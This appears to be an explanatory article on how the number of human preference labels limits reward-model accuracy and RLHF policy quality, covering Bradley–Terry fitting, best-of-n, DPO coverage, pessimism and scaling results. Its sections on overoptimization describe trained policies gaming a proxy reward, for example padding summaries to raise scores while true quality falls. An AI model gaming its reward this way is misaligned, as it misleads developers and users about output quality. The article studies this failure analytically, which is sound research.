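# How the number of preference labels limits reward model accuracy and downstream policy quality

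## From preference labels to a reward model and a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for what they want, such as a helpful answer or a good summary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to work from 2011 on learning from comparisons between behaviours. Researchers tried the modern form on simulated robots and Atari games before turning to language models. Many later projects copied the version OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which is described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

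People compare pairs of outputs, and each recorded choice is a *preference label*. A *reward model* learns from these labels to score any output. A second model, the *policy*, is then trained or selected so that its outputs score well. Labels cost money, and the reward model has to predict the labelers' preferences on a huge number of outputs they never saw. The number of labels therefore affects both the accuracy of the scores and the quality of the finished policy.

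According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), leading models now go through many rounds of preference training, mixed with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

### One comparison, step by step

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and a language model writes two answers. The first explains in two sentences that air scatters blue light more than red. The second is longer and attributes the color to the reflection of the sea. A labeler picks the first. The dataset gains one entry, which contains the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not the reason for the choice.

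The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer, which produces one number in place of a next word. Say that early in training it gives the first answer a score of 0.2 and the second 0.7. To set these scores against the label, one needs an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The standard assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If the first answer has score a and the second has score b, then

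P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

This is the logistic function of the difference a − b. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. In the example the difference is −0.5, so the reward model predicts a 38% chance that a labeler picks the first answer.

Adding 10 to both scores would leave that probability unchanged, so a single score means nothing until someone fixes a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero.

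The reward model gave the labeler's actual choice a probability of 38%. Training penalizes the model with the *logistic loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Here the loss is −ln 0.38, or about 0.97. A reward model that scored both answers equally would have had a loss of about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by changing the model's weights to push the first answer's score up relative to the second's. The strength of the push is one minus the probability, or 0.62 here. If the first answer had already led by 3 points, the loss and the push would both have been about 0.05, and this pair would have barely changed the weights. Minimizing the average loss over all the labels is maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

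The weights that produce these two scores also produce every other score, so training on one label changes the scores of answers on other topics. This lets a limited set of labels cover outputs nobody has judged, but the reward model can fit the wrong feature. The winning answer was correct, but it was also shorter and did not mention the sea. One label cannot show which of these differences explains the preference. Separating correctness from brevity requires more labels, on pairs where the correct answer is the longer one.

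The Bradley–Terry model allows for labeler mistakes. If the true scores of two answers differ by 0.5, the model implies that labelers will pick the worse one 38% of the time. Kaufmann and colleagues give the same formula for robots and games, where a labeler compares two stretches of behaviour and each stretch's score is the sum of the rewards for its steps.

### Pairwise accuracy

Researchers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from training. The model's *pairwise accuracy* is the share of these comparisons in which it gives the preferred output the higher score. The formal definition in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half a success, so a model that gives every output the same score gets 50%, the same as random guessing.

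A reward model's measured accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are in the test set. For Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023), labelers recorded which answer they preferred and how strongly, on a four-step scale. Meta's safety reward model was right on 94.3% of safety comparisons where the labeler had called one answer "significantly better", but on 55.3% of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure. Its 64.5% average mostly reflects how many close calls the test set contained. The helpfulness reward model's accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 80.0% across six test sets. Comparing 70% accuracy on one set with 75% on another therefore cannot show which reward model is better, or which had enough labels.

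Disagreement among labelers also keeps reward model accuracy below 100%. The labelers who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another on 72.6% of pairs. At that rate of agreement, a reward model that always picked the answer most labelers favoured would match a single labeler's choice between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on preferences from some of their labelers and tested them on preferences from the same people. The models reached 72.4%, which could be close to the best possible accuracy or as much as eleven points below it.

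A reward model's accuracy depends on where the test pairs come from, so *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy relative to a particular distribution of output pairs. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. If those outputs differ from the ones in a public benchmark, the benchmark accuracy may be misleading. *Coverage* is how well the labelled comparisons represent the outputs that the optimized policy will produce.

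Picking the best of several answers is harder for a reward model than judging pairs. The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) reports both pairwise accuracy and a stricter measure, which requires the reward model to rank the preferred answer above every alternative. With seven alternatives and a 90% chance of getting each comparison right, the model would get all seven right 48% of the time if its errors were independent. Errors on the same prompt are probably not independent, so the real drop may well be smaller.

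### Optimizing a policy against the scores

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats over many thousands of prompts without human labeling. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this stage.

Left to itself, the process can carry the policy a long way from where it began. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty and maximize

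average score − β × KL.

KL is the *KL divergence* between the new policy and the starting policy. It is the average, over outputs sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. It is zero if the two policies are the same. The constant β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a smaller β lets the optimizer move the policy further from the starting one to increase reward.

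*Best-of-n* sampling is simpler and doesn't change the policy's weights. The starting policy writes n answers, and the user sees the one that the reward model scores highest. The two approaches can also be combined. For *Llama 2*, Meta's team picked the best of several samples for each prompt and then trained the policy on the selected samples.

Best-of-n also moves the distribution of outputs away from the starting policy, and here the distance has a formula:

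KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the starting policy is log n − (n−1)/n. The formula can be derived by ranking the starting policy's possible outputs from worst score to best and giving each a position u between 0 and 1, so that a single sample is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n samples lands below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so the density of the best sample at u is n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the best samples gives the formula. The KL is 0.64 nats (natural-logarithm units) for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Because it grows roughly with the logarithm of n, raising it from 6 to 10 nats requires increasing n to about 60,000.

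Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the KL, although many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the true KL cannot exceed 0.69 however large n is. The formula is nearly right when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, which is usually the case for long answers but not for one-word answers.

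*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the logistic loss directly to the policy instead of training a separate reward model. Each output's score is how much more likely the policy is to produce it than the starting policy was. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO still implicitly limits drift because the starting policy stays in the formula as a reference.

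### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

The policy learns to maximize the reward model's score, called the *proxy reward*. The developer cares about the *gold reward*, which is the score from whatever source of truth supplied the labels. With human labels, the gold reward is the labelers' judgement, including any bad taste they have.

In an invented example, a news site collects 40 labels on summaries. In 31 of them, readers chose the longer summary, mostly because it had a fact that the shorter one lacked. The labels contain little other information, so the reward model learns to score longer summaries higher. The policy's summaries start at 50 words. Training lengthens them to 90 words, which makes room for more facts, and the proxy reward rises from 0 to 1 while the gold reward rises from 0 to 0.8. With further training, the summaries reach 250 words and repeat themselves,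 and the proxy reward rises to 3 while the gold reward falls to −0.5.

Past the peak, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls, which is called *overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, connect it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proxy scores don't show that the gold reward peaks at 90 words. To find the peak, the site would have to buy more labels by showing readers new summaries. A few more labels at the start, on pairs where the longer summary was merely padded, might have prevented or delayed the problem.

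Gao and colleagues avoided that expense with a *simulated annotator*. A large reward model labelled the pairs in place of people, and its scores defined the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its labels. Because the large model can score any output immediately, it is practical to trace the curve's rise and fall for different numbers of labels.

### What counts as a label, and who gives it

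"Number of labels" can mean several things, and papers do not always make clear which one they have in mind.

Preference datasets are usually measured by the number of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so their 33,000 prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These comparisons are far from independent, because the eight pairs of adjacent answers in a ranking of nine determine all the others. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Meta's team instead asked for one comparison at a time, to get as many different prompts as possible, and *Llama 2* reports 1,418,091 of these comparisons.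 Even if Ouyang and colleagues had nearly as many comparisons, theirs came from far fewer distinct prompts.

A dataset's label count can refer to individual votes or to the pairs being compared. For example, 9,000 judgements could be one vote on each of 9,000 pairs or three votes on each of 3,000, and a paper could truthfully describe the second dataset as 9,000 labels or as 3,000. The second dataset has fewer pairs, but taking the majority vote makes its labels more accurate. If the true scores differ by 0.5, a single vote favours the better answer 62% of the time and a majority of three does so 68% of the time.

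The judgements may come from hired contractors (Ouyang and colleagues had about 40) or from users who choose between two replies in a chat window. Another language model can also judge replies by following written instructions. Its judgements, called *AI labels*, are a cheap substitute for human judgement and can fail to match it. A simulated annotator may be the same kind of software, but its scores are correct by definition because the experiment treats them as the truth.

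Few human preference labels are public, largely because of how companies buy them. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a smaller contract at roughly $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and expects buyers to discard a good part of the early batches. The default terms often forbid the buyer to release the data. Labels work best on outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a team that improves its policy soon needs new labels. Meta's labelers worked in weekly batches for this reason. Lambert calls collection one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it, and nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix of human and AI labels those companies use.

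The public therefore has mainly older or smaller collections. Those listed in *Llama 2* include 176,625 comparisons of summaries from OpenAI, 122,387 comparisons of helpfulness from Anthropic, and 13,333 comparisons from WebGPT, an OpenAI question-answering project. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent addition. Anyone outside a large company who wants to study the effect of a tenfold change in the number of labels has to take subsets of collections like these or generate labels with a model.

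## Theory: what a limited number of comparisons can reveal

The number of labels a reward model needs depends on how much a judgement about one output reveals about others. At one extreme, the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, and thousands of comparisons can be enough to determine the score of every possible output. At the other, each output's reward is independent of the rest, so a comparison gives no information about outputs outside the pair. Real reward models fall somewhere between these extremes.

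### How the error shrinks as labels accumulate

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assumed a weighted sum. An answer might have features for correctness, length and politeness, in which case the labelers' taste comes down to three weights. For a language model, the features would be the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The maximum-likelihood weights, which minimize the logistic loss, then differ from the true ones by at most

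C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, and C depends on how widely the scores range. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Doubling the number of features takes about twice as many.

The constant C rises steeply with the range of the scores. When two answers differ by 4 points, labelers pick the worse one 1.8% of the time, and when they differ by 5 points they do so 0.7% of the time. Distinguishing a 4-point gap from a 5-point gap requires enough labels to estimate how often these rare choices occur. Learning which answer is better is much easier, since nearly every label favors the better one. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) lists two things that make a reward easier to learn, a large margin between answers and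 connectivity. If labelers compare A with B and C with D, but never compare an answer from one pair with an answer from the other, their labels can't determine how A's score compares with C's.

Zhu and colleagues proved a similar bound for rankings. When a developer splits each ranking into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, the n in the bound is the number of rankings, not the much larger number of pairs. When there are many rankings, fitting each one as a whole gives a smaller error than splitting it.

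These bounds assume the Bradley–Terry model is true. It fails if, for example, labelers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 70% to 30%, because no three scores can reproduce that pattern. Pukdee and colleagues show that in such cases training approaches the scores whose predictions are closest to the real preferences in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. More labels bring the reward model closer to this fit, which is still wrong about every pair.

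### An answer that won its only comparison

The bound applies to the average error over pairs like those in the dataset. If a feature rarely differs between the two answers in a pair, its weight can be badly wrong without adding much to that average. Training a policy to maximize the score may still shift it strongly toward outputs with that feature.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three answers whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Labelers compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times and with the third once. The first should beat either of the others 73% of the time. If it beats the second 731 times, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(731/269), or 1.00, with a standard error of about 0.07.

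The third answer appears in only one comparison, and that label wrongly favors it 27% of the time. The loss on that label is then ln(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the third answer's lead over the first in fitted score. A lead of 1 gives a loss of 0.31, a lead of 5 gives 0.007, and a lead of 10 gives 0.00005. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so the best-fitting lead is infinite. A policy that maximizes the fitted score will always give the third answer, which is worth 0, while the first answer is worth 1.

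Collecting more labels in the same proportions would eventually fix this, because labelers would compare the rare pair more often. But new preference labels usually come with new prompts and outputs, so a larger dataset also contains more pairs that labelers compared only once. The 2024 paper models this by letting the rare pair's share of the data shrink as 1/n. The pair then gets one comparison on average, however large the dataset is, and the policy still ends up with a worthless answer at least 9% of the time.

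Capping the scores is not enough to prevent the failure. The 2023 paper gives a counterexample with bounded weights and four answers, worth −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. All but one of the n comparisons are between the two bad answers. The remaining one compares the answer worth −1 with the answer worth 0, and the worse answer wins 27% of the time. The two bad answers share a feature that the other two lack, and the weight on that feature depends on that single label. When the worse answer wins, the fitted reward usually gives a bad answer the highest score. The expected loss from choosing the top-scoring answer stays above 0.1 for any n.

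In practice, developers stop training while the scores are still finite, often after one pass through the data. Zhu and colleagues offer a reason why this works. If all answers start with equal scores, one training step moves each score in proportion to the answer's wins minus its losses. In the three-answer example, the first answer has about 460 more wins than losses and the third has only one more, so the first stays on top. However, the rule favours answers that appear often. An answer that won 60 of 100 comparisons gets twice the score of one that won all 10.

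### Pessimism and coverage

A more principled repair is *pessimism*, which means subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each score and optimizing the result. Suppose the developer in the three-answer example caps any lead at 3 points. The third answer wins its only comparison and gets the full 3. But a single label leaves that lead uncertain by about 4.5 points (two standard errors), so the third answer's pessimistic score falls below the first answer's.

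Zhu and colleagues proved that a pessimistic policy falls short of the best policy by at most about √(d/n) times a coverage factor. This factor is small when the labelled comparisons are informative about the features of the outputs that the best policy would give. They also proved that, in the worst case, no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor.

A pessimistic policy can do well even if labelers never saw the best output. In the four-answer counterexample, none of the comparisons includes the best answer, worth 0.1. The best answer differs from the answer worth 0 in the same feature that separates the two bad answers, and n − 1 labels measure that feature. The data therefore cover this difference well, and the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as 1/√n.

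A pessimistic method, which subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each output's estimated reward, only needs the labels to cover good outputs. If a bad output scores high because of one lucky label, the margin cancels the high score. But the method also rejects a good output whose features no labeler has judged, and no calculation on the existing labels can correct this error.

The guarantee is hard to extend to neural networks. It requires known features and bounded scores, and Zhu and colleagues' error bound for nonlinear rewards contains a term that doesn't vanish however many labels there are. Their 2024 paper reports a small simulation, with 60 comparisons and one random seed, in which pessimism failed to stop overoptimization. They suspect that unbounded scores were the cause, and subtracting a finite margin from an infinite score does leave it infinite. Computing the margin for a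 large network also takes a lot of compute.

They suggest that the usual KL penalty partly serves the same purpose, since it keeps the policy close to outputs that the data cover. But it is a crude substitute, because the penalty for moving towards an output is the same whether a thousand labels support the move or only one.

### A ceiling set by the number of labels

The √(d/n) rule is little use for planning if nobody knows how many features effectively matter. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) instead studied, without using features, the most gold reward that M comparisons can add, whatever method turns the labels into a policy.

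Their model starts with a fixed pool of possible responses. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random share p of the pool relevant. Before anyone knows the prompt or the rewards, someone picks M pairs of responses, and labelers compare them. The starting policy chooses among the relevant responses knowing nothing about their rewards, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy can use every label, but its expected KL divergence from the starting policy must stay within a budget K. Its gain is its expected gold reward minus μ, and Aouad and colleagues proved that

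gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The gain can grow only as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of labels, whichever is smaller. When the KL budget is large, adding labels therefore raises this limit extremely slowly.

The proof has two independent halves. The half about the KL budget uses a standard inequality: for any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the starting policy. Take f to be t times the chosen response's reward above μ, where t is any positive number. The starting policy's choices have nothing to do with reward, so its chosen rewards follow the normal distribution, and the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing through by t gives

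gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The half about labels begins by counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Any other response is worth μ on average, whatever the labels are. The gain therefore cannot exceed Z, the highest reward above μ among the relevant labelled responses, averaged over prompts and rewards (Z counts as zero if none is above μ). The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

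gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the best t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

This half does not depend on which responses the labelers preferred. It would hold even if they reported the exact gold reward of every response they saw. The ceiling is therefore the same for perfect labels and for noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

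With σ = 1, the labels set these ceilings on the gain:

| Comparisons | All responses relevant (p = 1) | 1% relevant (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4 | 4.5 |

Multiplying the number of labels by 1,000 raises the ceiling by 38% when every response is relevant and by 80% when 1% are. The ceiling depends only on the product pM, so 100,000 labels at p = 0.01 give the same ceiling as 1,000 labels at p = 1.

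The label ceiling limits the gain only under heavy optimization. At p = 1, the KL budget is the tighter limit until it reaches 7.6 nats for 1,000 labels, or 14.5 nats for a million. By the best-of-n formula, those budgets correspond to about 5,400 and 5.4 million samples. At best-of-16, the KL divergence is 1.84 nats, and the limit on the gain is 1.9 whether there are 1,000 labels or a million.

### How close a policy can get to the ceiling

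To show that labels can deliver gains of this order, Aouad and colleagues chose √(2M) responses, rounded down, and compared every pair once. With 1,000 labels, this gives 44 responses and 946 comparisons. Perfect labels give a complete ranking of the 44. For a new prompt, the policy takes the ranked responses that are relevant, draws a random subset of at most e^K of them, and outputs the one ranked highest. Choosing the highest-ranked of s responses instead of a random one produces a KL divergence of at most log s, so the policy stays within its KL budget of K.

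This is best-of-n again, with a ranking in place of a reward model. The best of s normal draws lies about σ√(2 log s) above the mean when s is large, so the gain is of order σ√(min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Because log √M is half of log M, the construction comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling in the limit. With noisy labels, the policy ranks responses by their share of wins. The loss from ranking mistakes approaches zero as the number of responses grows, but the guarantee for small datasets depends on how noisy the labels are.

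Both bounds are loose for realistic numbers of labels. For 1,000 labels, the formula's ceiling is 3.9σ, but knowing the exact rewards of all 2,000 responses in the pairs would allow a gain of only 3.4σ, the average maximum of 2,000 normal draws. Picking the best of 44 ranked responses gains about 2.2σ on average, so the best possible gain at p = 1 is between 2.2σ and 3.4σ. The same reasoning gives a range of 3.3σ to 5.0σ for a million labels. Choosing each pair based on earlier labels might do better than comparing every pair, since a knockout tournament finds the best of 1,001 responses with 1,000 perfect labels. However, the theorem covers only pairs fixed in advance.

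### What the ceiling leaves out

Independence is the strongest of the model's assumptions. It implies that labels carry no information about responses outside the labelled pairs, but almost all the responses a reward model scores in use are outside those pairs. Taken literally, the theoretical model predicts no gain on newly written answers to new prompts. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylized measure of how well preference data generalize across prompts. Since nobody can measure p directly, the theorem is more useful for predicting the curve's shape than its height.

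There would be no such ceiling if the gold reward were a linear function of known features. With ten features, several thousand well-spread labels could be enough to estimate the weights and rank a billion unseen answers accurately, and in practice only the KL budget would limit the gain. A neural reward model learns features that generalize imperfectly to new answers, and neither theory quantifies how well they generalize.

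The construction also depends on comparing the same responses repeatedly. Suppose instead that each response appears in exactly one pair, which is closer to how companies collect preference data. Under the independence assumption, M labels then identify M winners but give no information about how those winners rank against each other. The better of two normal draws lies 0.56σ above the mean on average, so no policy could gain more than 0.56σ, even with a million labels. Aouad and colleagues' experiments, which a later section describes, use separate pairs like these and test on new prompts. Any growth they find with more labels must come from generalization, which the model rules out.

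The assumption of normality matters less, because the proof of the ceiling requires only that very good answers be no more common than under a normal distribution. Aouad and colleagues examined the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, and all four distributions had longer tails of bad answers than of good ones. If outstanding answers were more common than under a normal distribution, extra labels and extra optimization could both help more than the formula allows.

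The theorem doesn't explain why gold reward falls under overoptimization. In the lower-bound construction, each response's proxy score is its *posterior mean*, the average gold reward expected from it given all the labels. If labels are perfect, a response that won its only comparison scores 0.56σ above the mean, whereas maximum likelihood gives it an infinite lead. Because the scores are posterior means, any policy's expected proxy score equals its expected gold reward. A policy optimized against such a proxy can stop improving, but a larger KL budget can never lower its expected gold reward.

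The gold reward can fall only if some scores are higher than the evidence justifies, as in the three-answer example. Aouad and colleagues advise increasing the KL budget in step with log(pM), and warn that increasing it faster risks overoptimization. Their theorem implies that a larger budget eventually stops helping, but whether it also lowers the gold reward depends on the errors in the particular reward model.

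### Coverage when there is no separate reward model

DPO has no separate scores to subtract a margin from, and its loss depends only on the outputs in the labelled pairs. Suppose the starting policy gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives C. Labelers compare A with B, and A wins 75% of the time. With β = 1, a policy that gives A 75% of the time and B 25% fits these labels perfectly. So does a policy that gives A 3% of the time, B 1% and C 96%, because the ratio of A to B is the same. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO can end up at an infinite KL divergence from the starting policy in this way. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty avoids this because it measures the penalty on the new policy's own outputs, which would include C.

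They showed that for DPO to reach the best policy reliably, the data must have *global coverage*, meaning that for some constant C, no policy is more than C times as likely as the starting policy to give any output. For answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, C would have to be about 10^470. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs such a bound only for policies within a fixed KL divergence of the starting policy. This weaker condition can still be hard to meet, because a policy within that divergence can be far more likely than the starting policy to give some rare output.

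*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves how the number of labels needed depends on coverage. It compares DPO on a fixed dataset with DPO in rounds, which collects labels each round on fresh outputs from the current policy. It measures coverage by a number C that grows as the starting policy's outputs become less informative about the target policy. To bring the error in the policy's weights down to ε, any method that learns from a fixed dataset of the starting policy's outputs needs about C/ε² labels in the worst case. DPO in rounds needs about C × log(R/ε) or R²/ε² labels, whichever is larger, where R bounds the distance from the starting weights to the target. If C is 1,000, R is 7 and ε is 0.1, learning from the fixed dataset takes about 100,000 labels and DPO in rounds takes about 5,000, ignoring constants and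 some logarithmic factors.

The saving arises because coverage improves with each batch. The first batch of about C labels moves the policy part of the way to the target. Its new outputs are more like the target policy's, so labels on them are more informative, and the next batch moves the policy closer still. Kim and colleagues infer that large batches help most at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters. Their proof applies to policies defined by a weighted sum of known features, with labels that follow the true preferences. If an AI annotator supplies each round's labels, the policy will converge on the annotator's preferences, whether or not people share them.

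When fresh labels are unavailable, pessimism can help DPO as well. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, distinguish coverage of one good policy from coverage of all policies. If the best policy always gives an answer that makes up 1% of the labelled answers, its coverage coefficient is 1/0.01, or 100. If another answer makes up only one in a million, the coefficient for all policies is at least a million, because one possible policy always gives that answer. The known guarantees for plain DPO depend on the larger coefficient. In bounds of this form, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the coefficient, so plain DPO would need at least 10,000 times as many labels for its guarantee in this example.

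Their method, PEPO, splits the labels into separate parts and trains a DPO policy on each. Roughly, it gives each output the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A lucky label falls into only one part, so it can raise an answer's probability in only one of the policies, and taking the minimum removes that increase. Barla and colleagues proved that PEPO's guarantee depends only on coverage of the good policy. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO had similar guarantees, but their developers had to know the distribution that produced the labelled answers, which they usually don't know when the answers come from another company's model.

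The proof applies only when prompts and answers form a finite list, and the number of labels it requires grows with the square of the number of possible answers. It also requires many policies, 35 for ten prompts with ten possible answers each at 95% confidence. Barla and colleagues used two or three policies in their experiments on language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Plain DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. On two of the models, splitting the data further made PEPO worse because each policy had fewer labels.

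## Reward model accuracy measured on growing sets of human labels

Nobody can count the features that matter in a neural network, so researchers measure the effect of label count by training the same reward model on larger and larger portions of a dataset and testing each version on held-out comparisons. In the two best-documented cases, from 2020 and 2022, each doubling of the labels raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Later experiments with far more data showed that the gain depends heavily on the test set.

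### About one point per doubling

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired labelers to compare short summaries of Reddit posts. They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 of these comparisons. Validation accuracy rose by about 1.1 percentage points with each doubling of the labels and about 1.8 points with each doubling of model size. The eightfold increase in labels therefore raised accuracy by about 3.3 points, and doubling model size helped about as much as tripling the labels. Even the smallest set was well above 2,000 comparisons, the approximate level below which Gao, Schulman and Hilton later saw hardly any learning from a simulated annotator.

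Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went on to fit a formula. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with language models and choose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. This gave about 96,000 comparisons, of which they kept 5% for testing. They trained seven reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each model went through the data once at a fixed learning rate, so a single run showed roughly how accuracy depended on the number of labels. The results roughly fit

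accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/(8·10⁴)),

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but elsewhere it gives log 64 as about 4.2, which is the natural logarithm. Doubling the data then adds 0.015 × ln 2, or 1.04 points. In base 10 it would add only 0.45.

Raising accuracy by 5 percentage points takes e^(0.05/0.015), or about 28, times as much data. Starting from 80,000 comparisons, that is about 2.2 million. The gain from each extra label is inversely proportional to the number already collected. By this formula, adding 1,000 comparisons raises accuracy by 0.18 points for a dataset of 8,000 and by 0.02 points for a dataset of 80,000.

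Doubling the model's size adds about 0.5 points in this formula, half as much as doubling the data. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling model size helped more than doubling the data, so developers can't assume that the relative gains measured on one dataset will hold on another. When Bai and colleagues trained on the summary comparisons from 2020, accuracy changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, and no simple formula fit the results. They suggest this may be because a model with 6 billion parameters had written the summaries. Their own data also gave less regular curves when they mixed the helpfulness comparisons with *red-teaming* comparisons, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies.

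Meta had many more labels for its *Llama 2* reward models in 2023. It trained reward models of several sizes on the comparisons it had gathered by the end of each week. Larger models did better with a similar amount of data, and accuracy was still rising at the last batch. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) cite this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* as an improvement that continued up to 2.9 million comparisons. However, the curve follows Meta's own weekly batches, which total 1.4 million. The 2.9 million figure also includes about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets.

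Those batches differed in content as well as size, because labelers judged answers from the latest version of the chat model. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch to build its test sets, so each new batch of training data covered the same kind of answers as part of the test set. Some of the rise in accuracy may come from this better coverage. Training on random subsets of the full collection would have separated this effect from the effect of having more labels. Meta also needed to pool its test batches to detect gains this small. At an accuracy of 63%, a test on 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of 1.5 points, which is more than the typical gain from doubling the number of labels.

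### The ceiling from annotator disagreement

A formula like the one from 2022 predicts accuracy above 100% for a large enough set of labels. Measured accuracy has to level off well below 100% because the test labels contain mistakes.

Suppose one answer in every test pair is truly better, and a labeler picks the wrong one with probability ε. A reward model that picks the better answer with probability a will match the label if both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the measured accuracy is

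a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε.

If a reward model's true accuracy is a = 0.9 and the label error rate is ε = 0.25, its measured accuracy is 0.675 + 0.025, or 70%. A perfect reward model would score 75%. Label errors also shrink the measured differences between models, because each point of true accuracy changes measured accuracy by only 1 − 2ε points. Here, a measured gain of one point per doubling of the label set would correspond to two points of true accuracy.

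The rate at which two people agree is indirect evidence of ε. If both err independently with probability ε on every pair, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Bai and colleagues report an agreement rate of about 63%. Under these assumptions, ε would be 24.5%, and no reward model could score above 75.5%. A model with a measured accuracy of 72% would pick the truly better answer about 93% of the time. The fitted line would reach the ceiling at around 800,000 comparisons, so the 5-point gain it projects at 2.2 million would be impossible.

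The 63%, though, is how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 320 test pairs, not how often the crowdworkers agreed with each other. If the two groups preferred different kinds of answers, part of their disagreement reflects preferences that a reward model can learn from the crowdworkers' labels. The reward models did agree with the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did. The small sample also gives the 63% a standard error of about 2.7 points, and that error alone leaves the ceiling anywhere between about 70% and 80%.

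Labelers are also more likely to make mistakes on some pairs than on others. Meta's labelers agreed more often when the two answers clearly differed in quality. In the extreme case, two people would always agree on 26% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. They would still agree 63% of the time, but the ceiling on reward model accuracy would also be 63%. A 63% agreement rate is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 63% to 75.5%.

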